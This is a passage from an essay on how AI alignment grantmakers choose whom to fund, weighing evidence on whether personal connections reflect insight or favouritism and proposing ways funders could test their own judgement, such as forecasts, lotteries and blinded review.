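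Li then simulated what the NIH would have funded if panels had treated applicants connected to permanent members as if they were unconnected. About 2,500 of 93,558 decisions changed, and 4.5% fewer connected applicants won grants. The research funded in the simulation produced 2–3% fewer papers and citations, so the benefit of the reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. In the abstract of the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs.

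*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers were harsher on applicants whose work was closer to their own. If those reviewers didn't know who had applied, they could use their knowledge to find faults without being tempted to help someone they respected.

The NIH result applies only partly to alignment, because Li studied intellectual connections. The NIH bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application. In alignment, the person judging the application may be the applicant's former mentor or friend. A mentor knows much more about a researcher than someone who has only cited their paper, but also has more reason to be generous, so the effects of knowledge and bias could both be larger. An NIH meeting has about 30 reviewers, who can outvote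 one biased colleague, whereas a regrantor decides alone.

The simulation also leaves out people who never apply. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li asking whether a researcher who expects bias against her field or institution would put as much effort into research or an application. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li said that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a clubby field at all. A small loss of quality among this year's applicants could be worth accepting to attract better applicants later.

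### How have alignment grants turned out?

Nobody seems to have published the data needed to run the same test on an alignment funder. That data would include grantees' earlier ties to the funder, a fair measure of their results and, ideally, the later work of rejected applicants. The published evaluations cover only the results of a few grants.

The most systematic evaluation is Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which looked at two of the fund's early rounds at least two years after the grants. Some grants paid for things other than alignment research, including videos about alignment and a community centre in Moscow. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, then judged whether the grant had achieved its purpose.

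| Outcome | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30–40%, which seems to count only grants that beat expectations, as a share of those with enough information to judge. Including grants that met expectations gives 11 out of 17, or 65%. Depending on how the six unknown grants turned out, the rate for all 23 could be between 48% and 74%. Those six also received more than a third of the money, so the evaluation is least informative about the largest grants.

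Success was measured differently from grant to grant. Robert Miles, who made the alignment videos, was judged to have done better than expected because his average audience had grown from about 20,000 views to 107,000. The Moscow centre was judged to have met expectations largely on its organiser's own account. Neither measure is much evidence of whether the LTFF can recognise research taste.

Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. A colleague who read the full, unpublished evaluation agreed, and distinguished people who had already produced something valuable from those who merely seemed prestigious. This supports choosing people on their record rather than their status, though it rests on one evaluator's view of a few grants. Choosing on record also favours applicants who could afford to work unpaid until they had something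 to show.

The evaluation did not record which grantees the LTFF's managers already knew. The only figure on this seems to come from a discussion of an early round, in which a donor complained that living near a grantmaker, or knowing one, appeared to matter too much. A manager replied that he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees whose grants he had written up, which means he had dealt with about 8 of them (57%). He did not say what share of all applicants he had dealt with, so the figure doesn't show whether those applicants were more likely to be funded.

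Another analysis from the time estimated that 20 of one round's 23 grants, worth 73% of the money, went to recipients whom other donors would have missed. The analyst took this as a sign of success, and it may be, but it could also reflect managers funding their little-known friends. Two of the 20 grants, totaling $40,000, went to people without a specific project and depended largely on a manager's confidence in them.

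The LTFF later made far more grants than one volunteer could check. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who helped run it, report that it made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37% of applications, and 52 grantees asked it not to publish reports on their grants. An outsider trying to repeat the evaluation would have trouble even finding out what those 52 had planned to do.

In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's own review, Richardson describes three grants he thinks went especially well. He had recently joined Manifund's staff, said he had low confidence in his opinions, and wrote partly to attract donors to its next programme.

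| Grant | Amount from regrantors | Main signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, for a new approach to studying how AI models develop during training | $143,200 | Papers, later funding, talks at AI companies |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $37,000 | Subscribers up from 26,000 to 51,000, a larger team |
| An annual survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | A finished survey, though with about half the forum votes of the previous one |

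Timaeus is the most useful case because the connection is on record. Evan Hubinger, one of its four regrantors, had mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland at MATS. Another regrantor, Kidd, was from MATS. Richardson calls this the "sweet spot for regranting", because donors can use what Hubinger privately knows about other people's work. The information explanation is plausible here, since a mentor sees a researcher's thinking for months.

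But the signs of success are not independent of the connection. Hoogland told Manifund that public backing from its regrantors let other funders see who supported the work, and that he was fairly sure this had helped him raise more money. An endorsement from well-known people can help with fundraising whether or not they are right. The talks at AI companies may have come partly through the same contacts. Richardson's review also relies on trust, as the grant did, because he writes that he is not well placed to judge the research agenda and gives weight to endorsements from two respected researchers.

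The papers are better evidence, and he thinks they show that the agenda was worth pursuing. He also concedes that Timaeus would probably have found other funding, so Manifund mainly helped it start some months earlier. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded the survey, was less sure than Richardson that the grant was particularly good.

### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism comes from the former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that stopped operating in 2025 after several of the funders he criticises had declined to support it. He says their rejections gave no scores or benchmarks. He had previously spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against published criteria. He wants AI safety funders to do the same, so that staff have to explain any decision that departs from their stated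 goals.

Some of the funders' staff disagreed with him. One LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. That is wrong, since many foundations and public agencies publish criteria, and the ARM Fund has since published its own, though without points for each item. Another LTFF manager said grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement because they couldn't estimate cost-effectiveness well. A third person feared that applicants would game the scores.

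The lack of a scoring system is weak evidence of favouritism. NIH reviewers score each application numerically against written criteria, yet Li found bias among them. She also estimated that in the bottom quarter to third of panels, better applications were less likely to win. Published criteria would help applicants understand what a funder wants and make unexplained exceptions easier to notice, but a reviewer can still give a friend a generous score.

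The same critic used online profiles and staff biographies to count the backgrounds of AI safety grant staff at five funders. He found nobody who had previously made grants outside effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible that many of these funders grew out of. He also estimated that people with a research background outnumbered political advocates four to one on the grant teams, and thought this explained why the teams preferred research to advocacy.

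This is close to the bias Li measured, a preference for work like one's own. But he had an interest in the conclusion, because his group did advocacy. His count also doesn't measure results, and people from one movement may understand its researchers unusually well. It dates from 2025, before Coefficient's large expansion and the closure of the LTFF.

Other critics offer less evidence. One, citing conversations with funders but giving no examples or figures, wrote that most AI safety funding decisions rest on superficial markers, and that giving money out more evenly would probably not be much worse.

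Another critic listed well-funded alignment organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area and concluded that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for getting money. A respondent pointed out that the list covered only some of the recipients, and that people who care about AI safety tend to move to Berkeley to be near others in the field, and there they share offices, friends and sometimes partners with grantmakers. This overlap creates conflicts of interest, but living near a grantmaker is also partly a sign of commitment to the work. A list of recipients also doesn't show how similar applicants elsewhere fared.

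A critic from Lightcone Infrastructure, which could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, made almost the opposite complaint, that the funder had come to avoid anyone who might embarrass it, including most of the people who had founded the field. Those people had some of the best connections in alignment, so if he was right, connections were not enough to get funding. He also guessed, with much uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get funding, but Coefficient has since justified more than $70 million for it.

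The most troubling criticism of person-based funding comes from a researcher who had received early-career support. He said that funders had given many grants to newcomers, including MATS graduates, and that relatively little seemed to have come of them. He had no statistics, but as a beneficiary he had little reason to exaggerate how poorly the grants had done. He still wanted funders to make more of these grants, awarded to a higher standard.

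His standard was field-changing research, which few grants anywhere produce. Another researcher replied that the grants had tested the idea poorly, because funders should offer promising newcomers at least two years, ask for less output and judge how their thinking develops. Many of the grants had instead paid for a few months of training or a career change. Manso's model partly supports this reply, since short grants with early demands encourage people to choose safe projects.

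### The defenders' case

Defenders argue first that funders can judge people they know accurately and at little cost. One donor described giving several thousand dollars, with no conditions, to friends who were short of money while doing important work. A strong majority later won large grants or contracts from respected organisations, usually after years of further work. The gifts cost almost nothing to administer, and the donor had watched the recipients for far longer than any panel could.

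This story is encouraging, but the donor chose the recipients, reported the results and counted later grants as success. Friends of a donor in this field may also know other donors. Another supporter of the approach thinks an hour is enough to tell how promising someone is. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed barely more often than chance when they first compared the same two proposals. That is a reason to doubt such confidence, although judging a proposal differs from judging a person.

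A second defence is that when nobody in a small field will vouch for an applicant, a funder may reasonably suspect that other funders have already rejected them. In the invented example above, 30% of strangers would do good work, but the share falls to 20% among those whom one funder has rejected on merit, and to 12% after a second, independent rejection.

But the argument works only if the earlier funders looked at the work. If they turned the applicant down because nobody knew them, the rejection gives no information about the work's quality, and each new funder that treats it as a warning penalizes the applicant again for being unknown. Earlier rejection is not always a bad sign, either. At MATS, returning applicants were more than twice as likely as first-timers to make a mentor's list.

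Some defenders also worry that a less selective system would attract bad work. One alignment researcher expects that a large influx of public money would fill the field with useless projects, and that the people running them would then set its standards and decide who got the next grants. He thinks private funders have done better because they understood the problem well enough to care about it early. Alignment has no equivalent of a clinical trial to correct such mistakes, but the same is true when a closed circle of insiders makes the grants, and they may go on backing their favourites for just as long.

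The most popular defence of funding individuals is that several who received early support went on to build established organisations. Timaeus, Eleos AI and Neuronpedia, for example, all grew from small Manifund grants. These successes are real, but people chose them as examples after seeing how they turned out.

About 10% of MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded an active start-up in AI safety or security. To see how much hindsight matters, suppose regrantors had chosen 30 of these alumni at random. They could expect to have backed about three founders, and would have a 96% chance of having backed at least one. A skilled funder and an unskilled one could therefore both produce a short list of founders from a pool this strong. This doesn't show that Timaeus's regrantors were merely lucky, because most start-ups do less well than Timaeus.

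*Does peer review choose the best science?* explains that if researchers at elite institutions usually produce highly cited work, the NIH could look good at finding promising research by rewarding those institutions without reading any applications. An alignment funder could look good in the same way by backing only graduates of well-known programmes.

Manifund's public pages offer a partial answer, because they record each regrantor's reasons at the time of the grant. Hubinger knew Hoogland's work before the papers came out. If regrantors' strongest early endorsements usually went to the projects that later did best, hindsight could not explain the pattern. Checking this would require examining all the grants, including the unremarkable ones.

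### Which explanation fits better?

Connections probably give alignment funders useful information about applicants. Li found that even a connection as slight as one scientist having cited another made NIH panels noticeably better at telling good work from bad. A mentor or close colleague should know much more, especially about a newcomer with only one paper. Sempere's finding about experience also suggests that the LTFF's successes depended on what people had done, although it can't separate this from the effect of whom they knew.

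Alignment funders very likely show some favouritism too. NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work was close to their own, even though the NIH excludes close colleagues, uses large panels and requires scores. Alignment funders have fewer safeguards and closer friendships. But there is no good evidence on how large the effect is, and the critics' evidence is mostly about procedures and staff rather than the quality of the people funded.

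Network position probably matters most before anyone judges merit. Several of the funders find their own candidates or require a trusted person's approval first, so a researcher they don't know may never have their taste assessed. This can happen even if every grantmaker is fair to the people they consider.

Funding researchers the funder already knows can produce good results, because taste and network position are correlated. Good researchers become well connected when others notice their work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers have excellent taste, and a funder knows half of them but only 10% of the other 900. The funder then knows 140 people, of whom 50, or about 36%, have excellent taste. Among the 860 it doesn't know, the share is about 6%.

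A funder that picked at random from the people it knew would do more than three times as well as one that picked at random from the whole field, even if it had no ability to recognise taste. It would also miss half of the best researchers. Its record would look much the same as that of a funder that could recognise taste, unless someone compared connected and unconnected people whose earlier work was equally good.

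## How could a funder that backs people test its own judgement?

To tell whether it recognises taste or merely knows the right people, a funder needs a record of what it expected of each applicant, how it came to know them, and what they did later, whether or not it funded them. Most of this takes minutes to write down at the time but is very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Forecasts before decisions

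The easiest check is for each evaluator to write down, before every decision, the chance that the applicant will produce something valuable within, say, three years. The note should also give the reasons and any earlier ties to the applicant. Evaluators should write it before they confer, and they may lose little by not discussing the applicant first. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

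A funder that forecasts each person's chance of success can test its judgement by checking whether people with high forecasts succeed more often than people with low ones. This is more useful than checking whether the forecasts are accurate on average, for example whether about 30% of people given a 30% chance succeed. An evaluator who gives everybody 10% in a field where 10% succeed would pass that test with no ability to choose between people.

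Forecasts can also expose favouritism that a comparison of average results would miss. If a funder backs a friend over a stranger with a higher forecast, the record shows it immediately. If evaluators inflate their friends' forecasts, this becomes visible only once the results are in. Suppose they gave 50 friends and 50 strangers a 30% chance of success each, and 15 strangers but only eight friends succeeded. That would suggest they had been too generous to their friends.

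Stafford (2026), a cognitive scientist who studies research funding, describes a "shadow experiment" in which staff at funding agencies try to predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, without their predictions affecting funding decisions. UK Research and Innovation, a large public funder, is leading participation, and the organisers are recruiting funding schemes that will finish by the end of 2026.

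### Following the people turned down

A funder that follows only its grantees can't tell how well its scores predict success. Suppose it scores 100 applicants out of ten, funds the 20 who got at least eight, and finds that those who scored nine did no better than those who scored eight. The scores might be useless, or they might have separated those 20 from the other 80 very well. Wang notes that one study of disagreement among reviewers had data on only 227 funded applications out of 2,063. The missing applications probably included most of those that one reviewer loved and the others disliked.

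The funder should follow everyone it rejected, or a random sample of them, rather than only those who apply again. RoRI pointed out that people who reapply are more likely to have done well since they were rejected. The funder will still lose track of some people. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers in his study. A funder can keep track of more people by asking applicants, when they apply, for permission to contact them in two years.

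A performance gap between grantees and rejected applicants reflects both whom the funder chose and how much the grant helped them. A rejected applicant who does excellent work anyway is better evidence about the funder's judgement, particularly if the evaluators' notes show why they turned that person down.

### Outside judges and individual records

Someone then has to decide whose work was good. Outsiders could rate papers by grantees and rejected applicants, mixed together and without names, since Huber and colleagues' experiment showed that names strongly affect ratings. If three readers each spent an hour on each of 200 papers, this would take 600 hours, much longer than keeping notes. In a small field, some readers will recognise the author anyway. The funder can ask readers to guess who wrote each paper, and check whether correct guesses went with higher ratings.

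Funders can also compare the people who make funding decisions. In Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* (2025), an anonymous NIH-funded scientist proposes letting panels with better records fund a larger share of their applications. The scientist would cap the adjustment at 30% because the evaluations will be noisy.

Records of individual regrantors would be noisier still. Suppose one regrantor's grants succeed 20% of the time and another's 10%, and each makes ten grants. The better one will have more successes only 62% of the time, and fewer 16% of the time. Now suppose 13 regrantors, the number Manifund had in 2025, each make ten grants with a true success rate of 10%. There is a 61% chance that at least one will have three or more successes and look exceptional. Several years of records might justify moving some money between regrantors, but one good year wouldn't.

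### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, a funder accepts the clearly best applicants, rejects the clearly worst, and draws lots among the rest. The middle group can be large. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) gives Australian figures that account for chance in the assignment of reviewers: about 9% of proposals would always have won funding, 29% sometimes would and 61% never would. With 100 such applicants and 20 grants, about nine would get grants outright and 29 would enter a draw for the other 11.

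Many funders use a simpler lottery, drawing among everyone above a quality threshold. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object that a clearly better proposal can then lose to a clearly weaker one. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It draws only among proposals whose range includes the funding line, the estimated score of the last proposal it could afford.

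Goldberg and colleagues also found a flaw in the Swiss reasoning. They proved that if a funder fully trusts its statistical model of reviewers' scores, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as any lottery. A lottery therefore needs another justification, such as doubt about the model, fairness or a wish to learn something.

A funder can learn a lot from a lottery, because it creates two groups that differ only by luck. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) treated it as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the plausible range ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit or harm.

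That trial tested whether the money helped. To test whether a panel can pick people, a funder has to compare the panel's picks with others who also got money. A scheme at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation could allow this. According to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, the foundation filters out weak proposals, lets a panel choose the strongest for half the money, and draws the other winners at random from the rest. If the panel's picks later did better than the lottery's winners, the panel could probably tell who was more promising. Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers would separately show the effect of the money. Ideally, the foundation would keep secret how each winner was chosen, so that the panel's picks didn't gain prestige from being chosen that way.

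The British Academy's lottery has so far mainly changed who applies. Since 2022, the Academy has awarded grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences by drawing lots among applicants who pass a quality check. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose by six points. About 60% of applicants pass the check, and the Academy says 19% of applicants won in the 2025–26 round. If the pass rate held, roughly one in three of those who passed won. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

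The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, in which a jury picks out fundable proposals and a draw decides among them, offers some evidence on the research itself. An evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis, reported in Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, found that winning depended less on past citations than in the fund's ordinary programme, and that the projects' later citations varied more. About a quarter of grant holders said their projects had failed to meet their original aims, which is a good sign in a scheme meant for risky work. But the programme also hides applicants' names at first and tells applicants that failure is acceptable, so these results can't be attributed to the lottery alone.

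A German foundation that funds innovation in university teaching holds a lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2024 round, in which 6,033 people submitted a short outline. The foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals and funded 152. The researchers estimate that this cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone likely to apply had written a full proposal. Women's share of awards rose from 38% in the earlier round to 47%, but the earlier round was first come, first served, which may have had its own bias. The method would not suit a funder that backs people, because it rejects more than nine in ten applicants before anyone has judged them.

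A lottery held after full review saves much less. In Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021), funders who had tried lotteries called the savings "negligible" and worried about their reputations. Rejected applicants may mind lotteries less than funders feared. The head of the British Academy said they had become more accepting of the outcome, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

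*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) points out that a funder can compare its actual choices with the winners a lottery would have produced, without holding one. Suppose 20 of 100 fundable applicants already knew a grantmaker, and ten of the 20 grants went to them. A random draw would give that group at least ten grants less than once in 1,000 tries. The result would show that acquaintance, or something that goes with it, strongly affects who gets money. It wouldn't prove favouritism, since the people a grantmaker knows may be better.

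### Hiding names at first

Denmark's Villum Foundation funds unusual research through a scheme called the Villum Experiment. Three reviewers independently rate each anonymous proposal, according to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*. The foundation then checks the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants and disqualifies anyone who lacks the expertise. It reports that in earlier rounds everyone the reviewers put forward passed this check. Good anonymous proposals may therefore rarely come from people who can't carry them out, at least among applicants with an institution willing to host them.

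Success rates can differ between groups even when reviewers can't see applicants' names. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, studied 2,041 Villum applications and found a small gap between men's and women's success rates, concentrated in the life sciences. The gap disappeared once they accounted for discipline and experience. A blinded stage can thus help a funder distinguish its reviewers' bias from inequalities that arose before anyone applied.

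In an NIH experiment, reviewers scored real R01 applications by Black and white scientists with and without identifying details (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021, *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*). Taffe (2021), in *Blinding peer review*, writes that hiding identities only partly closed the gap in scores between the two groups. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that Black applicants' scores did not improve and that some reviewers worked out who the applicants were. If both accounts are right, the gap must have narrowed because white applicants scored worse without their names.

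A funder that backs people has to know who they are eventually, but it could first ask each applicant for a page on a problem they would work on and why, and have an evaluator mark it without seeing the name. The evaluator would then read the CV and references and give a second mark. The difference between the marks shows how far reputation moved the evaluator, and later results can show which mark was the better predictor. This adds little work, but some alignment researchers would be recognisable from a single page.

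### Regrantors and golden tickets

Giving budgets to separate regrantors helps only if they know different people. Suppose each of ten regrantors has a 10% chance of having met a particular newcomer. The chance that at least one of them has met the newcomer is 65% if their circles are independent, but still 10% if they all know the same people.

The closest evidence on whether individuals choose well on their own comes from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency where programme directors select projects without a panel. Wang cites Goldstein and Kearney's finding that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about. The projects the directors chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

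A golden ticket gives a panel member similar power, but for only one proposal. Villum reviewers have each had one "decisive vote" of this kind since 2017. The NSF announced in September 2026 that it would also try golden tickets, and Stone hopes that letting reviewers use their own judgement will attract better ones. Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use the tickets. In one set of Swiss applications that Wang describes, 22% of the unfunded proposals had a score above the funding line from at least one reviewer.

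Wang found no published comparison of golden tickets with other ways of spending the same money, so he tested the reasoning behind them on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. He took 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024 and compared rules for choosing which to accept if the conference had had a few more places. One rule favoured papers with a lone champion, meaning that the highest score was far above the second highest after adjusting for the average. Another took the papers with the highest average scores.

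With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted, the papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with a lone champion (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Papers with a lone champion did about as well as papers drawn at random.

This is a reason for a funder with a little extra money to consider the runners-up first. But it isn't a test of real golden tickets. A reviewer can give many proposals high scores, whereas someone with only one ticket has to choose the proposal that deserves it most, and that choice may be more informative. Wang also measured average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs. Villum has used decisive votes long enough to track how the proposals funded because of them turned out, and he suggests that it do so.

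### Small grants that grow

A funder unsure about a newcomer can start small and give more if the first results are good. Suppose one newcomer in ten is strong, and the funder has $3 million. It could give $100,000 each to 30 newcomers chosen at random and expect to fund three strong ones. Or it could give 100 newcomers $6,000 each, and then $100,000 each to those whose first work looks promising. If 60% of strong newcomers and 20% of the others pass that test, 24 people will get the larger grant, and six of them will be strong.

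The gain depends on how much the first grant reveals. If only 30% of strong newcomers passed, the funder would again reach just three of them. Manso's model suggests that people will choose safe projects if they know the next grant depends on quick success. The funder would do better to ask grantees what they learned and how they chose their next step. Austria's 1000 Ideas grants, at €50,000–175,000 for up to two years, show that a funder can openly accept failure in small grants. Vingre's account doesn't cover a scheme for enlarging the successful ones. Nobody seems to have compared grants that grow with larger ones given at the start.

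### How many grants would a test need?

Suppose 10% of a funder's grantees normally produce a notable result, and a better way of choosing would raise this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per group. With 50 per group, the funder would miss a real doubling about 70% of the time.

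| Rise in the share with a notable result | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | about 60 |
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 10% to 15% | about 680 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |

Few alignment funders make enough suitable grants to fill two groups of 200. BlueDot's small rapid grants will seldom produce notable research, and it makes about 95 larger grants to individuals a year, so filling both groups would take more than four years. Coefficient's public lists show a similar number of grants for 2026, but many are to organisations. The LTFF made grants fast enough in 2022 and early 2023 to reach 400 in about 20 months, but they paid for very different kinds of work.

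To test whether funding helps, a funder could award grants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers, so only one group would need money. Following three losers for each winner would reduce the number of winners needed from about 200 to 150. Following even more losers could not reduce it below about 125.

The last row of the table is the most discouraging, because most of a funder's value may come from the one grantee in 100 who changes the field. Doubling that rate would produce about four such people in a group of 200 instead of two, and that difference could easily be luck. A funder might therefore have much better taste than its rivals and be unable to prove it.

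Stafford and colleagues estimated that a British funder of health research would need a similarly daunting 264 funded studies to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate improvement from partial lotteries. Allocating the grants would take about seven years, and the final results would arrive around year 17. They recommend that several funders pool their grants. Alignment funders could do this more easily than most because they are few and already give money through one another, though they would have to agree on what counts as a good result.

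A funder needs far fewer grants to study its evaluators than to study the research it funds. Stafford and colleagues point out that 100 applications with four reviews each provide 400 reviews, but only ten awards if the success rate is 10%. A funder could therefore learn within a round or two whether seeing applicants' names changes evaluators' marks, long before it learned whether its grantees did better research.

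### What should count as a good result?

Citations are a poor measure of how useful research is to AI safety, though the alternatives have faults too. One reason is that companies keep some of their safety work private. A negative result that stops others wasting a year may also attract few citations. Vingre notes that most funders' monitoring misses what people learn from failed projects.

| Measure | What it misses | How people could game it |
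|---|---|---|
| Citations | Private work and useful dead ends | Choosing fashionable topics |
| Later grants and jobs | Good work by people without contacts | Collecting famous supporters |
| Use by other research teams | Theory that nobody can apply yet | Asking friends to adopt the method |
| Ratings by outsiders who don't see names | Value that takes years to appear | Writing for the judges' tastes |
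| Predictions that came true | Work that makes no clear predictions | Predicting the obvious |

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) measures risk in four ways rather than relying on average citations: extreme results, how disruptive the work was, how far researchers moved from their earlier work, and how much they stood out from others in their field. By all four measures, the NIH renewed risky grants much less often than safer ones. An alignment funder could use the last two to check whether its grantees are exploring, though neither shows whether the exploration was worthwhile.

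Expert ratings probably come closest to what funders care about, but errors in them increase the number of people a test needs. If judges recognised 70% of notable results and wrongly counted 10% of ordinary ones as notable, a real rise from 10% to 20% would look like a rise from 16% to 22%. A test would then need about 670 people per group instead of 200. Errors of this size are plausible, given how often researchers disagreed in Baig and colleagues' study, although finished work may be easier to judge than proposals.

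Grantees have less reason to game a measure if it never affects their own next grant. A funder could give an outsider a list of several measures before the grants begin, then use them only to judge its evaluators. The evaluators could still game the measures by backing people who were sure to succeed anyway. Comparing their picks with similar applicants who got no money would show how often they did this.

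### Is there time for this?

Many alignment researchers think dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, so a four-year test may finish too late to matter. Grantmakers who each commit tens of millions of dollars a year also have little time to study their own judgement. These are good objections to a large trial, and to any lottery or blinded panel that would delay urgent grants.

Cost is a weak objection to keeping records. If a funder gets 500 applications a year, spending ten minutes on notes for each takes about 83 hours. Checking on 400 of the applicants two years later, at half an hour each, takes another 200 hours. At $100 an hour, the total is about $28,000, or 0.3% of a $10 million budget. The funder would also learn some things in the first year, such as how many grantees already knew their evaluator and whether it had backed any of them over strangers with better forecasts.
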